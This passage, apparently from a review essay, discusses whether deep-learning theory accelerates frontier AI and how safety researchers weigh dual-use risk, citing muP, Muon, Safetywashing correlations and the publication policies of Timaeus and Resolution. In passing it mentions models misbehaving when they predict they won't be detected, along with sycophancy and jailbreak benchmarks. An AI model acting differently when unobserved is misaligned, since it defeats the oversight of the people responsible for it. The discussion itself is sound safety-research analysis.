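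One commenter argued instead that because deep learning theory is sophisticated, its failure to connect with frontier models suggests that the important complexity lies in the data. The commenter compared theories of training to the physics of single neurons, which helps rule out explanations of the brain but doesn't explain it. The reviewer replied that the theory of 2016 was sophisticated too, and that the experiment with random labels had already shown that data must be part of any explanation. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should be expected to do better if theory has failed so far.

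The reviewer also argued that simpler work has achieved more. Toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, led to sparse autoencoders. These tools split a network's activations into parts that people can interpret, and according to the reviewer, at least one frontier laboratory uses versions of them in production. This is a good argument against elaborate mathematics, but the reviewer is again crediting a form of theory.

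A commenter on the reviewer's essay about generalization objected that theories often look useless until they are nearly complete. For example, someone in the early twentieth century could have complained that no tool in physics explained the sun. The reviewer answered that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which resemble the known relationships between a star's mass and brightness, but it has no comparable understanding of the mechanism. But a science can go from explaining little to explaining a lot fairly quickly, so theory's small contribution to date is weak evidence of what it will contribute in the next decade.

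The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The reviewer wants much more theory research, but finds this version too modest because it doesn't try to uncover the algorithm that a particular network has learned. After reading more of the work that led to muP, the reviewer became slightly more positive about it.

### How the main cases do

| Result | Did frontier developers use it? | Did theory bring it sooner? | Compute-equivalent gain |
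|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Yes | No, they came from measurements | About 2.3 to 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction |
| muP | Unknown for most closed models; some open models use it | Probably, but nobody knows by how long | From none to about 1.8, depending on the baseline |
| Muon | Yes for several large open models; unknown for closed ones | Partly, since the central idea came from theory | About 1.1 to 1.9 in published tests |
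| Square-root rule for Adam's batch size | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data pruning theory | Unknown | Partly | About 1.2 in one language-model test |
| Data attribution based on infinite-width theory | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Edge of stability | No known remedy came from it | No, the main remedies came first | None known |

Scaling laws pass the tests of use and size, but they did not come from mathematical theory. None of the results derived from theory clearly passes all three tests.

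Muon comes closest to being a case where deep learning theory sped up frontier AI. Trial and error usually means varying existing settings, which could lead to something like muP but wouldn't turn AdamW into an optimizer that orthogonalizes its updates. Someone had to think of that operation, and theorists had a reason to. Muon's closest rivals, Shampoo and SOAP, also have theoretical motivations, so their existence doesn't show that developers could have done as well without theory.

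The size of Muon's gain and the explanation of its success both remain problems. If updates with random singular values work just as well, the theory led people to a good method for the wrong reason. That would still count as acceleration, but theory's main contribution would have been to suggest something worth trying, which is less than Simon and colleagues hope for.

### What secrecy hides

Frontier laboratories publish little about how they train, and this affects each test differently. When a laboratory doesn't mention a method, outsiders learn almost nothing about whether the laboratory uses it. How much a method helps at frontier scale is also usually private, because only the laboratories can afford to run the comparison.

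Timing is the hardest thing to establish. A lab may find a rule through its own experiments and keep it secret, and a theorist may publish the same rule two years later. Outsiders who then learn that the lab uses the rule are likely to credit the theorist, even though the lab already knew it.

Secrecy could make theory look either less or more important than it is. Laboratories may not disclose where they use theory, but they also rarely announce that they tried a theorist's method and dropped it, while academics have good reason to publicize any success. Simon and colleagues are mostly academics, so they too are judging the largest laboratories from outside.

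Some of the researchers who developed muP have worked on GPT-4 or at xAI, so frontier laboratories do employ people who know the theory. But their employers may have valued them mainly for other skills.

Developers of open models are easier to study, and their use of theory is mixed. Moonshot AI adopted the Muon optimizer, while DeepSeek fitted a formula for its learning rates. These companies may depend more on public research than their closed rivals, which can use more compute for private experiments. If so, the published record overstates how much theory helps the largest laboratories.

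### If AI agents run the experiments

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it, which would make today's theoretical work pointless. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems. The reviewer found this their weakest answer, largely because the two sides disagree about how useful the theory is now, and neither offers measurements.

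The three tests suggest that automation might reduce the head start that theory provides, because agents that can set up and run thousands of small experiments would make trial and error faster. For example, a search for muP's scaling rules could cover four parts of a transformer (the embedding, hidden, output and normalization layers). If the initial weights and the learning rate of each part could either stay constant with width n or scale as 1/√n or 1/n, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. Testing each at two widths and seven learning rates would take about 92,000 runs. At 10¹⁸ operations per run, the search would use about 1.5% as much compute as the larger Apertus model. A sensible search would need far fewer runs, because many combinations would fail immediately. People's time, rather than compute, was probably the main obstacle in the past.

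Large-scale behavior is harder to test, because one run of Apertus's size uses as much compute as about six million of these small ones. Agents could find hundreds of changes that help a small model, but a laboratory could test only a few of them at full scale. A theory that predicted which gains persist at scale would then be more useful than it would be today. Current theory can't do this in general, so researchers still train larger models and fit a curve to find out whether an advantage like Muon's shrinks with scale.

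## How do safety-motivated researchers weigh the dual use?

Safety-motivated researchers mostly agree that speeding up the arrival of powerful AI has a downside. They disagree about how large it is and whether people can judge it well for their own projects. Some avoid any work that raises general capabilities, while others think such work can help safety.

### What is a lost month worth?

A researcher who wants to compare the benefit and the cost can ask whether

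p × B > a × c

On the left, B is how much a project would lower the chance of a catastrophe if its results came in time, and p is the chance that they do. On the right, a is the counterfactual acceleration in months, and c is how much each lost month raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose a project on training stability would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 20 in 100,000 if safety researchers could use the results before very capable AI arrives. Suppose it would also give developers a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, which might bring very capable AI forward by about 4 days, or 0.13 months, after the adjustments in the example two sections ago. The table shows the benefit and harm in chances per 100,000.

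| Chance that the results arrive in time | Expected benefit | Cost if a lost month adds 20 | Cost if a lost month adds 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 10% | 2 | 2.7 | 27 |

The project is worth doing in only one of the four cases, when the results will probably arrive in time and a lost month adds little risk.

People in this debate differ widely about how much a month of acceleration affects the risk of extinction. In a 2023 exchange about publishing interpretability research, an advocate of stricter norms guessed that such norms could change the speed of AI progress by about 10%, and that this would change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. If powerful AI is five years away, 10% is about six months, so each month would change that chance by between 17 and 170 in 100,000.

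### Avoiding work that raises general capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety without also improving general capabilities. Supporters of this rule accept that the balance between the two is what ultimately matters, but they don't trust researchers to calculate it for their own work. Most of the safety benefits lie in the future, so a researcher can find an argument that almost any project does more good than harm. Competition between companies encourages the same conclusion.

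A rule is harder to interpret loosely when it has a measurable test. In computer vision, supporters suggest measuring general capability by accuracy on ImageNet. Work on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, passes this test because it tends to lower that accuracy. If it became the best way to raise accuracy, capabilities researchers would quickly take it up, and supporters think safety researchers should then move on.

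Under this rule, safety researchers shouldn't work on muP or new optimizers, because both are meant to produce a better model from the same compute. They could work on progress measures for grokking, which track what a network has learned without improving its learning. The rule works less well for scaling laws. Fitting a formula to existing runs doesn't improve any model, but the Chinchilla correction changed how developers allocated their compute.

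Another argument for avoidance is that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, so adding people can't speed it up. Suppose that solving alignment takes 25 years of sequential work plus 900 researcher-years that many people can share, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away. A project that completes all 900 researcher-years but brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for the sequential work, which is one too few. The harm from each lost month isn't constant in this example, because alignment can still be solved in time if AGI arrives up to 12 months early, but not if it arrives any earlier.

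People who make this argument expect theory to need the most sequential time, because researchers may have to replace a field's basic concepts several times before they understand a problem clearly. Observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people. So they are more comfortable with unusual theoretical work, even if it might advance capabilities, as long as researchers don't publish large advances that could speed up AI. They also warn that an unusual idea could shorten the remaining time by more than a mainstream one, because someone else would probably have had the mainstream idea within months or a few years. By this reasoning, a new learning-rate rule is likely to speed up capabilities slightly, while a deep theory of learning has a small chance of speeding them up a lot.

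### Accepting small accelerations

Other researchers think this rule gives up too much. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF helps models do what people want, and that also makes them easier to sell. Its defenders say that avoiding such work would mean abandoning realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. They would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities than one unit of safety progress alone. They would judge research by

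safety progress − X × acceleration

which is the earlier comparison with X as the cost of a month.

They also roughly estimate that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored its effects on capabilities, this work would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends so much on compute. Over five years, a 1% speedup would save about 18 days, and an average safety project would contribute only a tiny share of that.

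Critics argue that alignment researchers' work on InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with human feedback, made ChatGPT arrive much sooner. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Defenders reply that the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to let anyone use the system for free. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. Defenders would therefore object to the release, not the research. This distinction is fair for a company that controls both, but a researcher who publishes a method can't control how other companies release products based on it.

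The defenders are much more sympathetic to the acceleration argument when it is made against building bigger models to study safety problems sooner. Such projects advance capabilities on purpose, and researchers could do most of the same safety work later, when models of that size exist anyway. On this view, it is fine for a safety researcher to reproduce training failures in small transformers, as Wortsman and colleagues did, but not to train a record-sized model to learn how it behaves.

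They also think that safety-motivated people have accelerated AI almost entirely by deliberately advancing capabilities, especially with GPT-3, rather than through side effects. The history of scaling laws partly supports this view, since OpenAI probably sped up the field more by acting on its formulas than by publishing them.

### Judging each result separately

A third group would decide case by case, because the effect of a result depends on what other people will do with it. Anthropic described such a procedure in 2023. The company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and formally reviews difficult cases. It doesn't explain in detail what it considers safe to publish because it thinks doing so would be irresponsible, so outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

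In the 2023 exchange about interpretability, both sides accepted that some results should stay private, but they disagreed about the default. One side would withhold a result only for a specific reason, as physicists once did with findings that bore directly on nuclear weapons. It argued that withholding all of physics because it might help someone build a bomb would achieve nothing. It also argued that a researcher who isn't trying to improve training is unlikely to do so by accident, since many people are trying and find it hard.

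The other side replied that anyone who wanted to build AGI as fast as possible would do a good amount of interpretability research. They added that interpretability teams at companies that build frontier models feel some pressure to produce work that helps their colleagues. Part of this disagreement is easy to test, and the two sides discussed a bet on whether good engineers would put any of one leading researcher's interpretability work among the ten most useful things to read.

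Much research on training dynamics would need review even under the more permissive default. Developers can use a new optimizer or a remedy for loss spikes in their next run, which is already a specific reason for caution. By contrast, the H3 architecture is so far the main documented case of interpretability research influencing language-model design, and its importance is disputed.

### Can capabilities research help alignment?

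A 2022 forum post, *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, defends a view that many safety researchers reject. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what AGI would look like. On this view, people need to understand how AGI works before they can align it, and they will learn this through capabilities research. Starting early might also make progress more gradual, whereas waiting until researchers had far more computing power might lead to a sudden burst that left little time for alignment. The author points out that some current safety research uses language models and couldn't have begun before they existed.

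Commenters on the post objected that most capabilities researchers don't try to understand their systems. One compared them to engineers who test a new engine and learn only that it runs better or worse than expected. To understand the engine, they would have to measure the temperature, pressure and friction inside it. Another commenter said that speeding up capabilities is like putting every safety researcher to sleep for a few years, unless it makes later progress more gradual. This commenter doubted that it would, because if existing hardware can already run AGI, only the algorithms are missing, and finding them sooner just brings AGI sooner.

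A third commenter asked which of two futures would be better for safety:

- Ten years to prepare, with access to the kind of system that will become AGI only in the last two.
- Six years to prepare, with access to that kind of system throughout.

If a year of safety research with access is worth k years without it, the longer future is worth 8 + 2k and the shorter one 6k. The shorter future is better only if k is greater than 2. A value that high was easier to defend before researchers had any powerful language models to study. They now have many, so speeding up the next generation gives them less new to study.

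The engine comparison is more favorable to training dynamics than to most capabilities research, because people who study training measure what happens inside the model. But they can learn a lot from small networks and the saved checkpoints of open models, so the benefits of understanding are a reason to study training but not to make frontier training cheaper.

### What researchers on training dynamics say

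The clearest statements come from people who work on singular learning theory, which tries to explain which solutions a network will learn. The theory describes an idealized learner that prefers solutions with low free energy:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples and λ measures how complex a solution is. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 1, and a complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy (27 versus 79), but with 100,000 the complex one does (1,115 versus 2,012). The learner should therefore switch from the simple solution to the complex one as the number of examples grows. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for similar transitions in real networks, hoping to catch dangerous abilities or values as they form.

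*Announcing Timaeus*, the 2023 launch announcement of a research organization that works on both subjects, acknowledges that fundamental progress in either could speed up AI development in the medium term, as could bringing more scientists into alignment. Timaeus promised to set up institutional ways of handling the risk by the end of its first research sprint. When a reader asked about publication, Timaeus replied that its policy was "not publish-by-default" and that it would decide project by project. It judged that its projects at the time posed no significant risk.

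In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet, the mathematician who established this research agenda, said the risk depends mainly on whether capabilities progress will stall for lack of theory. If developers can build dangerous systems without any deep new insight, he thinks a little more theory will hardly change when those systems arrive. If progress does stall, a better account of how data shape a network's structure might help developers design an architecture that restarts it. He calls that the main way singular learning theory could do harm.

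The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that alignment could also be stuck for lack of theory. Theoretical research is clearly worth doing if only alignment is stuck, and clearly harmful if only capabilities are. If both are stuck, or neither is, researchers have to compare how much theory would help each. Murfet suspects that only alignment is stuck, because capabilities progress has needed essentially no theory, while experiments haven't helped alignment much so far. He would reconsider if capabilities progress stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.

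Murfet also told AXRP that he had no systematic way to make this judgment. His answer could look foolish within six months, because a single theoretical result can suddenly explain many experiments. He would still go ahead unless someone had a very strong argument against it. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it.

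Murfet's view of capabilities progress fits most of the evidence on past theory, with muP and Muon as partial exceptions. But the failures of past theories are less reassuring about a theory that succeeds. In 2025, Hoogland described a long-term goal called patterning, in which developers adjust the data during training to give the model exactly the properties they want. He hopes this could give models specified values, but he also lists capabilities among the things it would control. Such a theory would probably become more useful for training stronger models as it became more useful for alignment.

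### Would developers have found it anyway?

RLHF is evidence that developers sometimes wouldn't have found a result soon on their own. Although it was commercially valuable, researchers motivated by alignment worked on it before those motivated by profit did.

One safety researcher made a related estimate for robustness. About 50 papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2022 were on the subject, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's work. Most addressed problems with current products, and the researcher guessed that only about ten competitors were doing the kind of robustness work that matters for very capable AI. People who take AGI seriously choose unusual questions, so their work is less likely to be overlooked among similar work.

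This argument is weaker for research that directly cuts training costs, because every large laboratory and many academics have a reason to do it. It applies better to singular learning theory, which Murfet said had very few researchers in 2024. Developers are therefore least likely to duplicate this kind of training-dynamics work, which also has little record of helping them.

When a project measurably accelerates capabilities, even a few days of acceleration can mean a large loss of safety work. Suppose 1,000 people work full-time on safety and each lost day removes only the work they would have done that day. Four days would then remove about 11 researcher-years of work. A project that took three researcher-years would have to be almost four times as useful as average safety research to make up for that loss. This is a good reason for safety researchers not to develop optimizers, but it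 hardly applies to the many studies that give developers no measurable gain, because they cause almost no acceleration.

### Does secrecy slow safety research more than developers?

When programs that used language models to carry out tasks on their own appeared in 2023, they surprised many people working on alignment, although some had expected them. One alignment researcher worried that policies for handling infohazards (information that could do harm if it spreads) would cause more such surprises, because safety researchers would keep insights from each other while capabilities researchers discussed theirs freely. The same researcher still thought the policies were right on balance.

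Withholding a result probably does little to slow large laboratories when they would see it in their own training runs, as with growing attention logits. Academics and small safety groups might miss the result, because they can't afford such runs. Withholding a new idea such as Muon's orthogonalized update would slow developers more, since they might not think of it for some time.

Sharing results privately could avoid part of this trade-off. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives the exchange of ideas as a main reason for bringing many kinds of alignment research into one organization. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organizations that compare notes every six months will do so only six times before it arrives. Colleagues can talk every day without publishing. But a larger organization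 has more people who could leak a result, and researchers elsewhere can't use or check a result that stays private.

Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review", because this helps it collaborate with other groups. This is a more open policy than Timaeus had in 2023, although several of the same people are involved. In its launch announcement, Resolution doesn't explain who will carry out the review or what would lead them to withhold a result.

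### What changes if AI systems do the research?

In 2022 and 2023, people mostly argued about whether human researchers were speeding up AI, but by 2026 they were also arguing about how to use AI systems as researchers. Resolution launched in June under the name Sequent, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its founders' view that "alignment is not on track". The founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

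Resolution argues that it may now be possible to automate alignment research, though perhaps not in time. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run experiments. Frontier models have begun to contribute to mathematical research, and recently helped disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. They still lack the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Resolution argues that theory can partly make up for this weakness. An automated researcher can produce a lot of work that only looks like progress, and people can catch more of it if every idea has to make sense in theory and pass an experiment.

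Timaeus started with a grant of $142,000. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new organization has a base grant of $108 million and could receive another $52 million, depending on its hiring and need for compute. With this funding, Resolution could produce far more safety research than Timaeus did, and it will also have more results that need dual-use review.

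Automation makes slow theoretical work more attractive by raising the chance that it will finish in time. But it may also make the months after research is automated more valuable for safety. Suppose safety researchers make one unit of progress a month today and would make ten a month with automated help. They would lose one unit if an insight brought automated research a month closer, but ten if it shortened the period between automated research and superintelligence by a month.

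This assumes that safety researchers can use the best models. Resolution expects developers to keep some frontier models from wide release for long periods and to share them only with groups that have good security. If capabilities researchers have those models and independent safety groups don't, the last months before superintelligence could be worth much less to safety than in this example.

Jeremy Gillen, who works on the theory of how minds and agents reason, draws a different conclusion from the same short timelines. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he writes that most safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, which means that p in the comparison is low. He therefore considers work to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research, though he still thinks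 the research is worth continuing.

Gillen joined Resolution despite worrying that its work on automation might improve AI capabilities and leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing models and avoid research that could improve general abilities. That may be difficult, because Resolution also plans to collect data on how experts choose research questions, so that models can acquire better research judgment. A model that learned this from alignment researchers might be better at capabilities research too. Gillen writes that by joining, his team isn't endorsing everything Resolution does, and that Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions of the issue.

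## How can a researcher choose less dual-use questions?

A researcher can rarely estimate how many days a planned project would bring powerful AI forward. Simple rules for choosing questions are easier to apply, and five seem useful for research on training dynamics:

- Measure general capabilities as well as safety, and prefer work that improves only safety.
- Predict which behaviors a model will learn, and leave lowering the loss to others.
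- Choose questions that developers have already answered or have no commercial reason to ask.
- Study failures and unwanted generalization.
- Decide in stages what to publish and to whom.

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the rule about measurement. The other four combine published suggestions with inferences from examples such as muP and Muon. All five fail in some cases.

### Measuring capabilities as well as safety

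*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends first measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, such as how well an image classifier detects unusual inputs. Researchers then measure whether anyone could use the method to raise general capabilities, with accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games as a proxy. More accurate classifiers usually detect unusual inputs better. If each extra point of accuracy normally comes with half a point of detection, a method that raises accuracy by 2 points and detection by 5 improves detection by 4 points more than the accuracy gain alone would predict.

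The reasoning comes from differential technological development, an idea Nick Bostrom set out in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Even if people can't stop a dangerous technology, they may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and a protective one is worth most if it comes first. Suppose project X would bring safety methods forward by six months and powerful AI by one, while project Y would bring safety methods forward by two months and powerful AI not at all. X gives safety a lead of five months and Y a lead of two, so a researcher who wants the longest lead should choose X. Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving a safety-capabilities ratio, which favors Y, as does their advice that cautious researchers avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

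In a post for the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author apply this thinking to individual research areas. They prefer work on honesty to work on truthfulness. A truthful model needs accurate beliefs, suitable confidence and honest reporting, and accuracy is already the main goal of capabilities research. An honest model only has to say what it believes. They see a risk in honesty research too, because a lie detector might uncover knowledge that developers could use to improve a model's performance. Training models to avoid gaining power should make them slightly less capable, because it restricts their options.

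### How closely do safety benchmarks track capability?

This rule works only if a safety metric measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked whether common safety metrics do.

The team collected results for 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve capabilities benchmarks, including MMLU. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

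capability score = w₁ × benchmark 1 + w₂ × benchmark 2 + … + w₁₂ × benchmark 12

If there were only two benchmarks and they rose together, each would have a weight of 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on one and half a standard deviation above average on the other would score 0.71 × 1.5, or about 1.1. In the study, a single score of this kind accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models.

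Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, this is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n)

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

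| Benchmark or metric | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| RMS calibration error | has confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| GCG | resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
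| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA track general capability about as closely as an ordinary capabilities benchmark does, given that capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety.

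Sometimes the choice of metric determines how dual-use a question is. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, adds a term equal to accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy.

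Ren and colleagues conclude that a property closely tied to capability will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse. By this standard, studying sycophancy is a better choice than trying to improve TruthfulQA scores. But the correlation between a benchmark and capability is calculated across existing models, and it may not apply to a particular project. For example, a researcher who compares calibration methods on one fixed model can use the Brier score without accidentally measuring differences in capability. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important.

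*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses Ren and colleagues' code and data to select nine benchmarks that don't simply track capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had classed an earlier version of those ratings as an alignment benchmark, which shows that the categories are unsettled.

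Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such correlations depend heavily on the metric and the models. One of their benchmarks asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 for the first nine models tested. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared when the team increased the number of models from 7 (correlation −0.64) to 18 (0.02). Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory, but the warning about small samples applies to anyone who uses this test on a handful of models.

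### Where measurement fails

The test works best for methods that change a model. Research on induction heads would have passed because it didn't improve any model's accuracy, but it still influenced the H3 architecture. The test can also miss stability fixes that only help large training runs.

The second measurement covers some of these cases if researchers take it literally, because it concerns whether anyone *could* use the method to raise capabilities. A researcher with a new analysis tool should therefore try the obvious commercial use before concluding that the tool has none.

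Researchers also can't control how others use their metrics. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. That part's correlation with capability was 0.77.

### Predicting behavior instead of lowering loss

Some alignment researchers would rather explain what trained models do internally than how training works. One of them expects most of the science of optimizers to help people design better optimizers but reveal little about the models those optimizers produce. Applying this view to training dynamics suggests trying to predict which behaviors a model will learn. That application is an inference, but it fits the history of muP and scaling laws, which helped developers plan and improve training without helping anyone foresee deception.

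The rule fails for skills, though, because they are also behaviors. A method that predicts which data will teach a model to flatter users could probably also predict which data will teach it algebra. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming ability, which is a behavior, and the forecast was useful for planning a product. The rule is therefore safer to apply to a study of one unwanted trait than to a general method of prediction.

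### Choosing questions that developers won't act on

A researcher can choose questions that developers have already answered, since publishing an answer can't give it to them any sooner. This is an inference from cases such as growing attention logits. A researcher can also choose questions that developers have no commercial reason to answer, since they probably won't use the results to build stronger models. This resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on neglected problems. They expect problems to be neglected when they involve rare disasters, harm spread across society or the distant future.

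Researchers can misjudge which questions are dual-use. RLHF, for example, became commercially valuable after safety researchers had developed it. Such a mistake speeds up capabilities more when the question is neglected, because other researchers would have taken longer to reach the result. Outsiders also can't see what laboratories already know, which makes it hard to tell whether a question is neglected. And if developers have no reason to use a result, it may not make their models safer. Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledge this problem for models that avoid power, since few militaries would want them.

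### Studying failures and unwanted generalization

Most machine-learning research tries to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers worry about rare misbehavior, particularly when a model predicts that it won't be detected. Supporters of studying the worst case compare it to computer security, which takes different skills from making software work. Ren and colleagues' results give some support to choosing worst-case questions, because resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve with capability.

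But developers want to fix many failures too. Loss spikes waste their compute, and false statements make their products harder to sell. A collection of failures can also turn into an ordinary capabilities test. ANLI, a language benchmark, was built from examples that fooled the best models of the time, yet its correlation with capability was 0.82 by 2024. The rule is most useful for failures that neither raise the training loss nor annoy customers.

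### Publishing in stages

Researchers can choose a level of openness between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) treats openness as a continuum. One of its suggestions is to give access only to trusted researchers or organizations that accept specific terms.

Before starting a project on training dynamics, a researcher could reasonably write down which results would justify a delay. They could then show the results to a few outside reviewers, publish the findings, and release the code later if it still seems safe. This sequence is an inference from the publication policies of groups such as Anthropic and Timaeus. It fails when the finding itself is the useful part. For example, anyone who hears that orthogonalizing the updates makes training more efficient can write their own version of Muon.

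### Four sample projects

The table applies the rules to four possible projects. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| | New learning-rate rule | Small-scale predictor of loss spikes | When a trait emerges in training | Data-attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves only safety? | No | Unlikely, but small runs may not show it | Probably | Depends on how well it selects training data |
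| Predicts behavior? | No | No, it predicts a failure of training | Yes | Partly |
| Little use to developers? | Partly, since they have alternatives | Partly, since large laboratories see spikes anyway | Depends on the trait | Partly, since they have cheap filters |
| Studies unwanted behavior? | No | It studies a failure that developers also want to fix | Yes for sycophancy, no for algebra | Depends on the behavior traced |
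| Suits staged publication? | No, one line can reveal it | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The learning-rate rule fails the measurement test because its purpose is to lower the loss. It would still do little harm, because developers can already fit good formulas. The two criteria conflict here, but the decision is easy because the project offers almost nothing to safety.

The loss-spike predictor is harder to judge. It predicts a failure, but developers pay to avoid that failure, and smaller companies might gain a lot from the predictor. A researcher could keep Wortsman and colleagues' method of forecasting from small models but use it to predict something else, such as how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. However, the smallest models may not show this behavior clearly enough to forecast it.

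Sycophancy is the kind of trait best suited to a study of when traits emerge. A researcher could test saved checkpoints from several open models without training anything large. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were more sycophantic, so a rise in sycophancy during training might only mean that the model was becoming more capable. To account for this, the researcher should compare checkpoints with similar capability scores from different models, and use more than a handful of models. If the method also reveals which data produce useful skills, that part can wait for outside review.

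The obvious commercial use of data attribution is choosing training text. The researcher could select text with the new method, train a small model on it, and compare the result with a well-tuned model trained on text chosen by a low-compute classifier. If the new method reached the same loss with 8% less compute, its compute-equivalent gain would be 1.09. That equals about 11 days of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, before any reduction for overlap or limited adoption. With a gain that large, it would make sense to publish findings about particular behaviors first and hold back the code. If there were no gain, the researcher would have much less reason to wait.

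To settle such conflicts, a researcher can roughly estimate how much the project would accelerate capabilities and weigh that against what safety researchers would learn. This is a better guide than counting how many rules the project passes.

### Can anyone foresee how others will use a result?

Critics of these rules can argue that research's effects on capabilities are hard to predict. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to reasoning models. Ren and colleagues found that even how a benchmark relates to capability was hard to predict by argument. They warn against relying on verbal distinctions without measurements, and three of the rules here (predicting behavior, avoiding what developers want, and studying failures) are such distinctions.

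One reply is that researchers have to choose a question before they have anything to measure, so they can use the verbal rules first and run the measurements later. Another is that many of the important uses were easy to foresee. Muon, muP and the Chinchilla scaling law all came from work intended to make training more efficient, so a researcher who avoided only the obvious cases would have avoided all three. H3 is the main example in this field of a use that was hard to predict. Other unforeseen uses may have gone unrecorded, so the rules reduce the risk by an unknown amount.

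### Isn't better understanding useful for everything?

Some people think the overlap between capabilities and alignment is the best place to work. The blog post *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* recommends it mainly to capabilities researchers, but also to alignment researchers. It argues that alignment is underexplored, involves basic machine-learning problems such as learning from little feedback, and produces results that can help a product launch. Others hope for methods that improve both safety and capability, so that even developers who care only about capability will adopt them.

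A capabilities researcher who follows this advice and moves into the overlap probably does more for safety without accelerating AI more than before, but a safety researcher who makes the same move may accelerate it more. The post's topics include factuality, instruction following and the supervision of very capable models. Ren and colleagues found that benchmark scores for all three correlate highly with capability, so those scores would probably improve without help from safety researchers.

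Understanding training better can help both safety researchers and developers, but not always equally. Data attribution, for example, probably helps safety researchers more than developers, unlike a better learning rate.

### Do researchers judge their own work too leniently?

Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire, called an X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers explain how their work affects the balance between safety and capabilities. In its completed sheet, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) claims to speed up general abilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. That is plausible for a conceptual paper, but nothing on the form would prevent researchers from assessing their own paper on optimizers just as leniently.

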